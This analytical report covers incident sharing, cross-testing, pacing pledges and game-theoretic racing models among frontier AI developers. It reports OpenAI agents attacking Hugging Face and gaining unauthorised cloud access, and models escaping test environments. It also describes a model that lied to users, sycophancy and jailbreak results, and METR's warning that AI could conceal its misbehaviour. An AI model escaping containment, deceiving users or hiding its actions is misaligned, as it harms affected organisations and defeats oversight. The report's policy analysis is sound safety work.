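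Faster exchange in July might have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had logs of its agents, but nobody had connected the two. On 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical details to every large developer on 16 July and ask them to search their logs, OpenAI might have connected the attack to its agents before they gained that access.

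If OpenAI had told other developers in late May what its staff had seen, Anthropic and Meta could have begun looking for similar incidents almost two months sooner. Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of the Hugging Face attack and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The Forum's agreement was broad enough to cover such a warning, since it lists autonomy as an example of a capability of concern, but it did not oblige OpenAI to send one.

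The later reports were detailed, though OpenAI decided how much outsiders could examine. It gave about 1,300 agent transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, and METR praised this as a precedent. But OpenAI asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Another developer would want those instructions to check whether its own tests might produce the same behaviour.

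### Three months of silence in Australia

An OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. Fladgate recounts that the public learned of it on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. Days later, OpenAI disclosed incidents involving American federal agencies. The Australian government called the disclosure inadequate, and the review it ordered made 18 recommendations, including one to consider making it compulsory to report such incidents within a fixed time.

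Neither Fladgate nor Piper Alderman says when OpenAI told the Australian government. The three months could therefore include time before OpenAI noticed the access, time when it knew but had not told the government, and time when the government knew but had not told the public. Each delay would need a different remedy. A prompt warning would have let other governments check their own websites for similar visits during the summer.

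Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has said the company was slower than it wanted to be because it had to work through enormous logs and consult the affected organisations. This explains why a full account takes weeks, but a first warning requires much less work. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

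### Testing a rival's models

A company can report only the failures it notices. A rival testing the same model may find others, because it uses different methods and has no reason to overlook faults. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards turned off, and both published their results in August.

OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at following an operator's rules when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, largely in simulated conversations. It judged o3 at least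 as well behaved as its own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied too readily with harmful requests. All the models from both companies except o3 showed some sycophancy.

Each company had designed its tests around its own models, so the scores were a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Neither could examine how the other used unreleased models internally. The results were also dated by the time they appeared, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5.

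The two companies later discussed a legally binding version. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each would let the other test its commercial models through the API that paying customers use, and neither would keep the other's data. The ban on keeping data would protect trade secrets and make copying harder, but depending on its wording, it could also stop a tester from proving a disputed finding later. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the deal would exclude unreleased models, so it would not have covered the internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Elon Musk has proposed that rivals test one another's models before release, which would come closer to covering such models.

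Accounts of the deal's status conflict. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported it on 21 September 2026. Its source did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the July attack, and both companies declined to comment, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. In late October, Fladgate still described the talks as under way, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) claims that the deal had fallen through at the contract stage. Since neither company has confirmed signing, the safest assumption is that no such agreement is in force.

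### Making it safer to report

Aviation faced the same problem in 1974. In December a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

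Two years later the FAA, the American aviation regulator, arranged for NASA to collect reports of errors and near misses. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a neutral body that protects them. It is hard to tell how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft and training improved over the same years.

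Anonymity would be much weaker in AI than in aviation. The FAA supervises hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies could have filed a report about hundreds of frontier agents escaping a test. A clearing house could still hide a company's name in reports of routine faults such as jailbreaks. Reports of larger incidents would need legal protection instead.

The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to explore "limited use" protection, which restricts how far the authorities can use a company's voluntary report against it. However, Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of its planned AI law left out this protection. The protection should cover only the report, not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape the consequences of a disaster by reporting it quickly.

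Legal protection doesn't guarantee a steady exchange. A 2015 US law shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks through a government system. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the number of signs shared dropped by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and that most of the drop came after one federal agency stopped contributing. A network that depends on a few large contributors can collapse when one leaves, and AI has only a few large developers.

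Compulsory deadlines remove a company's choice to keep quiet about an incident, but they usually run from when the company discovers it. OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, so even a 24-hour deadline would hardly have sped up the disclosure. A duty to report near misses would have applied earlier, at the alert of 27 June or even in May, and someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation might then have reviewed the decision to continue.

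The Forum opposes such a broad duty. It argues that minor incidents should be reported voluntarily, that broad definitions would make important reports hard to find, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, but its worry about volume is sound. In adversarial tests that could be completed only by escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs, according to Asianet Newsable. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 reports. A rule could exclude attempts that the test was designed to provoke and cover any unauthorised contact with an outside system, even if it did no damage.

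The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies must state the cause of an incident before they have found it. European cybersecurity law deals with this by requiring reports in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition of a loss of control requires death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the risk of catastrophe has clearly grown. A company could therefore dispute whether the July attack was a critical safety incident.

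Reports under SB 53 also go to the state, which will publish an anonymous summary once a year, starting in 2027. By then other developers will have replaced most of the models concerned. To help those developers, the state would have to share the technical details within days and warn victims such as Hugging Face directly.

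## Agreements to slow development

A developer can warn a rival about a jailbreak with little interruption to its own work, but slowing down gives rivals time to overtake it, while everyone shares any safety benefit from the delay. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

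### How competition sets the speed

Gan quantifies this pressure with a model in which a disaster at one developer ruins them all. The model has three equal developers in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses how much to devote to research into stronger models, and uses the rest to serve customers.

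More capability research shortens the period, but less than proportionally. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches each level of capability. Cutting the share devoted to capability research from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has happened yet:

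hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard from using a model of the current capability, and k is the hazard from each step up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75 per cent.

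Delay gives developers time to learn more about safety before they reach the dangerous levels, but it also means they spend more months at each level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it, so delay reduces the risk overall. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and they would have no reason to slow down even if they acted together.

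The developers also compete for a commercial prize, which makes up half of what they stand to gain at the end. A one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

If one developer alone arrives a month later, it loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff by waiting and another 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning, or 2.75 per cent in all. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if all three developers took a month longer. When only one does, H falls by V/3, because the other two-thirds of the hazard comes from its rivals. The developer accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.25 per cent. If all three slow down together, their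 odds of winning don't change, and the delay is worthwhile once V reaches 0.25 per cent. V must therefore be 33 times as large for a developer to wait alone as for all three to wait together.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
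| Three race, each spending 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule without a deadline is close to a ban, because it leaves capability research only 0.06 per cent of computing power. No leading developer has proposed anything so strict. A rule that adds at most a year is closer to what politicians might accept, and under it the probability is 47 per cent.

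Requiring developers to put more computing power into safety is much less effective without a limit on speed. When every developer must put in 25 per cent, racing developers use all the rest for capability research because each step is less dangerous. This compensation effect keeps the probability of disaster at 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 per cent. The White House Accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

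### One developer's restraint, and full publication

If one of the three developers alone cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. They slow down a little because each now has about an even chance of winning the prize and gains less from extra speed. The probability of disaster falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. Gan's formulas imply that the restrained developer would finish about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning would drop from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent.

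A smaller cut is no more efficient. A developer that alone cuts its research share to 10 per cent lowers the probability to 68 per cent, while a rule limiting all developers to that share would lower it to 52 per cent.

In the model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all choose the slow pace of a common rule without any agreement on speed. They would advance together, so none could win the prize by working faster. Each would also move the whole industry's hazard and arrival date in the same proportion, so it would balance the two as they would be balanced under a common rule.

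In practice, publication would not fully remove the discoverer's advantage, because even a short delay gives it a head start and companies would keep their most valuable findings private. Foreign rivals would also read what was published, which the model leaves out. Criminals would read it too, and defenders would lose the months of early access they use to repair software.

### What the figures rest on

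Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based on its own judgement. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a lead if developers raced this hard, and how much a common rule would then change, but not whether they do race this hard.

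If the probability of disaster at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. By Gan's formula, the period under the rule lasts about 48 months. A developer acting alone then accepts a month's delay if V is at least 1.7 per cent, about seven times the threshold for all three developers acting together. Slowing down still depends on others, but much less. If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model can't explain the assumed racing speed at all.

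The model makes other simplifications that matter. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't respond to a rival's lead. Revenue from customers doesn't count towards its payoff, although real developers need it to pay for their chips. The model also assumes that the danger ends with the period. It leaves out the public's losses, so even the common rule may allow development that is too fast.

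### Who slowed down in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's safeguards, and from 2023 it included a promise to pause development if they were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Gan's model predicts this choice for a company whose rivals are close behind.

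According to the law firm Holland & Knight, after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused work on its next Astra model and also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI said the training pause was two weeks long. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared frontier AI development to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, though the developers had no formal agreement to slow down.

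On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computers unaided at a certain rate would have to pass set safety checks before its developer could train it further or release it. Companies might also limit computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. Third, non-democratic governments would join, with inspections to verify that they complied.

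Fladgate recounts that the heads of three rival developers supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. There was soon some evidence for his view. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved adept at lying to users in tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold a model that lies to customers, whatever its rivals did. Zuckerberg's argument is weaker for disasters that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

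Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had nevertheless delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (passage quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

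| Period | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop stronger ones | 14 days |

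### Can a developer slow down alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down alone, so the claim that nobody can is literally false. This is consistent with Gan's model, in which a racing developer has already chosen the speed at which a little less risk is worth as much to it as a little more chance of the prize. The first weeks of delay therefore leave it barely worse off, because the reduced risk nearly makes up for the reduced chance of the prize. With Gan's numbers, arriving six weeks after two evenly matched rivals lowers its chance of the prize from 33 to about 31 per cent. The loss grows as the delay gets longer.

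The companies also had reasons of their own for these delays. OpenAI had lost control of its own agents and faced investigations, and Anthropic was protecting its most valuable property, its model weights, from theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month for this purpose. Meanwhile, Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

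Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't confirm how long the delay is. Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic alone also decides when the safety work is good enough for training to begin.

It is hard to judge how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company that leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that loses six weeks still brings as much progress as 21 months did before.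 Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this may not mean that investors expected no harm from the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These gave customers new alternatives, but Google had probably trained them well before, so the releases don't show that it sped up to exploit Anthropic's delay.

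Amodei also hopes that rivals will follow because of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He says companies become much more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that a company that stays at the front to set an example also pushes its rivals to build stronger models. A slower schedule is also harder to imitate than a new safety test, because each week of delay reduces the lead that made the company attractive.

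### If only American developers slow down

An American rule would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common expectation that they would take the lead if American companies slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. They train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that others have shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

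Holding back a finished model doesn't slow the growth of capability. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the long delay of Mythos are examples. A developer can still use an unreleased model, including to build the next one, so a delay can widen the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about.

A limit on computing power or on automated research would slow progress in capability itself. ChinaTalk expects the Americans to lose part of their lead under such a limit, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Giving up a large share of one's chips therefore loses less ground than it seems to. Similarly, in Gan's model, giving up half the research share loses only four months. The argument is weaker if spies can steal weights or methods, because Chinese developers would then not have to wait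 for a release.

### Pledges that wait for others

A developer can avoid the risk of going first by promising to slow down only if its rivals do. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same.

In the first example of the cooperation game, each developer got 10 if both were careful and 4 if both were careless, while a careful developer with a careless rival got 0. A developer that slows down unconditionally therefore risks getting 0. If it instead signs a pledge that takes effect only when its rival also signs, it still gets 4 if the rival refuses, and each gets 10 if both sign. Signing can't leave a developer worse off than refusing, so the trust threshold for signing is zero.

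A binding pledge that takes effect only if both developers sign works even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer could get a payoff of 12 by betraying a careful rival. If the developer refuses to sign, the rival isn't bound by the pledge and won't be careful, so the developer gets only 4.

Once the pledge is in force, though, developers are again tempted to speed up secretly, because one that does gets the payoff of 12. The pledge removes the risk of acting first but not the risk that a rival will cheat, so it needs penalties and some way for rivals to notice cheating.

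With more developers, a pledge's success depends heavily on how many must sign. Suppose one company has signed and each of five others will independently sign with probability 0.8. If all five must sign, the pledge takes effect with probability 0.33. If four are enough, the probability rises to 0.74, but a company that expects the other four to sign may prefer to stay out and keep developing quickly while they slow down. Requiring all five to sign removes that option, but it also lets any one of them block the pledge.

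Treaty negotiators also have to choose whether an agreement can take effect without some of the major states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and some of them have never ratified it, so it is not in force. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did not require every major emitter to ratify. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, and so did not limit American emissions.

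A company may also sign because it expects never to have to act. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June pledge as one that "never has to be kept", on the grounds that some rival will always refuse. A pledge that took effect once a smaller group agreed, such as the four largest American developers, would be a better test of sincerity. It would also need to define "slowing down" precisely, or the signatories could argue about whether they had begun.

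### Pausing together after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause specified work on it and tell the others, who would pause related work of their own. The developers would then study the danger and add safeguards, and each would resume only when it met an agreed safety standard.

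Without such a scheme, a developer that finds a danger in its own model must either ignore it or stop while its rivals continue, which makes careful testing a commercial risk. If everyone stops, the developer that reported the danger doesn't fall behind. In Gan's terms, it bears the loss of 0.25 per cent a month from waiting but not the 2.5 per cent loss from worse odds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause in development, from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. They could also sign an agreement with one another, or hire one auditor to test all their models. In the strongest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Under the voluntary version, the first company to pause could fall behind, because the others may decide not to follow. An agreement between competitors to hold back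 their products could also break competition law.

The scheme fails if nobody reports a failed test. A company can avoid a pause by testing badly or by using tests that its model can distinguish from real use, though a shared auditor makes this harder. A company that is behind has an incentive to exaggerate a danger because a pause stops the leader too, but a pause on all related work would also keep the trailing company from catching up. A warning can also show rivals that a capability is within reach, and a careless rival might hurry to build it. Developers may disagree most about when to resume, since each extra week of a pause helps whichever company has the weakest models or the most safety work left to do.

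Jakub Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November 2026, would set the stopping point in advance through common limits based partly on perplexity. He suggests that before passing a limit, developers might have to develop, for example, a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports the perplexity figures he published, which are on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 0.91, and powerful skills in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7.

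A limit of this kind can apply before anyone has built the dangerous model, so no company has to admit to a failed test. But Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date, as Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The companies' figures also aren't comparable yet. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. A simple comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any limit, and Anthropic would have good reason to reject it. Going first put OpenAI at a small disadvantage, because its figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position. When Infobae reported the proposal on 23 November, it found no public reply from other developers and no signed agreement.

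### Calls for a legal speed limit

In a November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic is trying the same idea with its own 14-day rule, which exempts safety work. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, each model can still help build its successor for about 92 per cent of that time under a 14-day wait, and for about half of it under a 90-day wait.

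Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, according to UA.News. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also asked for limits. Freedom Bunker reports that the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions, but the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections may strengthen the case for a law in Congress.

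The deadlines that the Accord's signatories accepted on 3 December concern audits and internal controls, and none limits the speed of development. Anthropic's delay lasts until January 2027, and Amodei has said he will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by then. Any extension would move the company further into the range of delays that Gan's model predicts would put a developer acting alone at a real disadvantage.

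## Monitoring rivals and verifying what they do

A pledge to slow down is of little use to a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping it. Monitors can provide the evidence, but a company has to give them access and can usually withdraw it later, so monitoring requires ongoing cooperation. With monitors in place, each developer can act on their findings and rely less on trusting its rivals' intentions.

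In the first example of the cooperation game, a developer had to think its rival was at least 67 per cent likely to be careful before it would cooperate. Suppose the developer puts the chance at 50 per cent, and an evaluator inside the rival company then reports whether the rival is keeping to the agreed level of safety. The evaluator clears a careful company 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent. A clean report raises the developer's estimate to 83 per cent, which is enough for it to cooperate. A bad report lowers it to 6 per cent.

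If only one developer admits evaluators, it reassures its rivals but gets no such reassurance from them. It may still benefit if its openness persuades them to be careful, but it can't base its decisions on evidence about them until they admit evaluators too.

### What monitors can see

Satellite pictures show large data centres along with their cooling equipment and power lines, which can be used to roughly estimate how many chips a site can run. The number of chips limits how much training the site can do. If it has 100,000 chips and each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a 60-day training run there can use at most about 2 × 10^26 operations. The pictures don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires access to the company's records.

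| What a monitor observes | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity at a site | The most computing power the site could have used | What the computing was for |
| Records of a training run | The size and dates of that run | Runs at other sites, and how capable the model is |
| Records of internal use | Which staff and programs used a model, and when | How much the model sped up research |
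| Number of safety staff | How many people the company pays for the work | Whether the work is any good |
| A passed test of a dangerous skill | The model has the skill | What else it can do |
| A failed test of a dangerous skill | The model didn't show the skill that time | Whether it could with better tools or more attempts |

Evaluators can only infer a developer's intentions and future progress. An evaluator at Anthropic, for example, could confirm that the company has not begun pretraining its next model, but not when it had originally planned to begin. Records can also be misleading. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect the tools that record AI agents' actions as they would other security-critical infrastructure.

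### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a model in which the value of monitoring depends on how dangerous the technology is. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a risk of disaster at each moment that stays the same or grows with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause while above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

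Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r. If the firms pace, they advance side by side at speed g and never cross the threshold. If one falls behind, it races to catch up while the leader usually waits, although a leader with enough to gain may race on for a while or for good. When the firms are level but far above the threshold, even this strategy tells them to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. An agreement to pace can therefore come too late.

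The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the firms can't keep pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer stable |

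Racing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so they are better off racing if the hazard is smaller than that. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it is willing to slow down alone only if the hazard is larger.

Suppose that time is measured in years, g is 0.5, α is 0.6, β is 0.4, r is 0.3 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.12 a year. The boundaries are then 0.10 and 0.30, and the hazard lies between them, so the firms can end up either racing or pacing. Pacing for ever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 5 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing for ever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.12), or about 4.55 times. Both firms prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's own examples, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5 per cent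 of its payoff if it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing. By the same formulas, it gains about 7 per cent if the rival starts pacing instead.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard, and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9 in the example, the boundaries drop to 0.02 and 0.06, and constant racing stops being stable. But if the hazard starts at zero and climbs slowly, racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, because the racers stay close to the threshold, where the danger is low.

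### A hidden lead

All of this assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed lag. Both firms pace until one sees that the other has stopped pacing, and then both race forever.

In an example with the same numbers and a lag of six months, firm A secretly goes from half speed to full speed in January. Firm B notices in July, when A releases the first model from the faster programme, and immediately goes to full speed as well. But B's faster models don't reach customers until the following January. A keeps a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and once both firms' faster models are in use, its profits are about 10 per cent higher than if the two were level.

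| Lag before rivals can see | Lasting lead, in full-speed work | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.55 | 5 |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 4.77 | 5 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 5.00 | 5 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 5.45 | 5 |

If the lag is longer than about six months, a firm gains by cheating and the agreement fails. An evaluator who could tell B about A's speed within three months would restore the agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes this point about embedded evaluators, and adds that a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Such openness has no effect if the hazard is below the lower boundary, since the firms would rather race anyway. It is unnecessary above the upper boundary, where pacing can hold however long the lag. Between the boundaries, openness makes pacing possible, but the firms may still race because each expects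 the other to.

Real lags may be shorter than six months. Anthropic was already holding back Mythos in February 2026 and announced it in April, so rivals may have waited about two months to learn of it. The model assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release, though the system that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. Including that danger would make secret racing less attractive to a firm considering cheating, but it would also mean that a disaster could happen before anyone knew of the breach. The model also assumes that firms can't speed up safety research by spending more on it.

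### Faster news can hurt

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), links trust between firms to how quickly they detect that a rival has stopped. In the model, only advancing the technology creates danger, and a firm that stops can't start again. Its rival learns that it has stopped after a random delay. If firms see each other stop immediately, they halt at or before a definite level of technology. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first keeps losing ground and facing danger until its rival finds out.

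They then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In their numerical example, the hazard of racing is extreme, at an average of one disaster a year if time runs in years. Suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop:

- With an average delay of three years, both can stop on an agreed date. Waiting to see whether the other has really stopped would mean too many dangerous years.
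- With a delay of one year, waiting to check is cheap enough to be tempting. Both wait, and neither stops.
- With a delay of six months, it pays to stop first, because a willing rival will see it and follow soon.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help. Cutting the monitoring time from three years to one destroys the agreement, and there is a reason to stop again only if it falls to about seven months or less. Even slight trust matters when the danger is this great, and the exact figures shouldn't be applied to real companies. But any companies that promise to stop on the same day could plausibly be tempted to wait for proof.

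### When more knowledge raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a well-known older model, reaches a gloomier result about information. It describes a single race among several teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the other teams' safety levels have no effect. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

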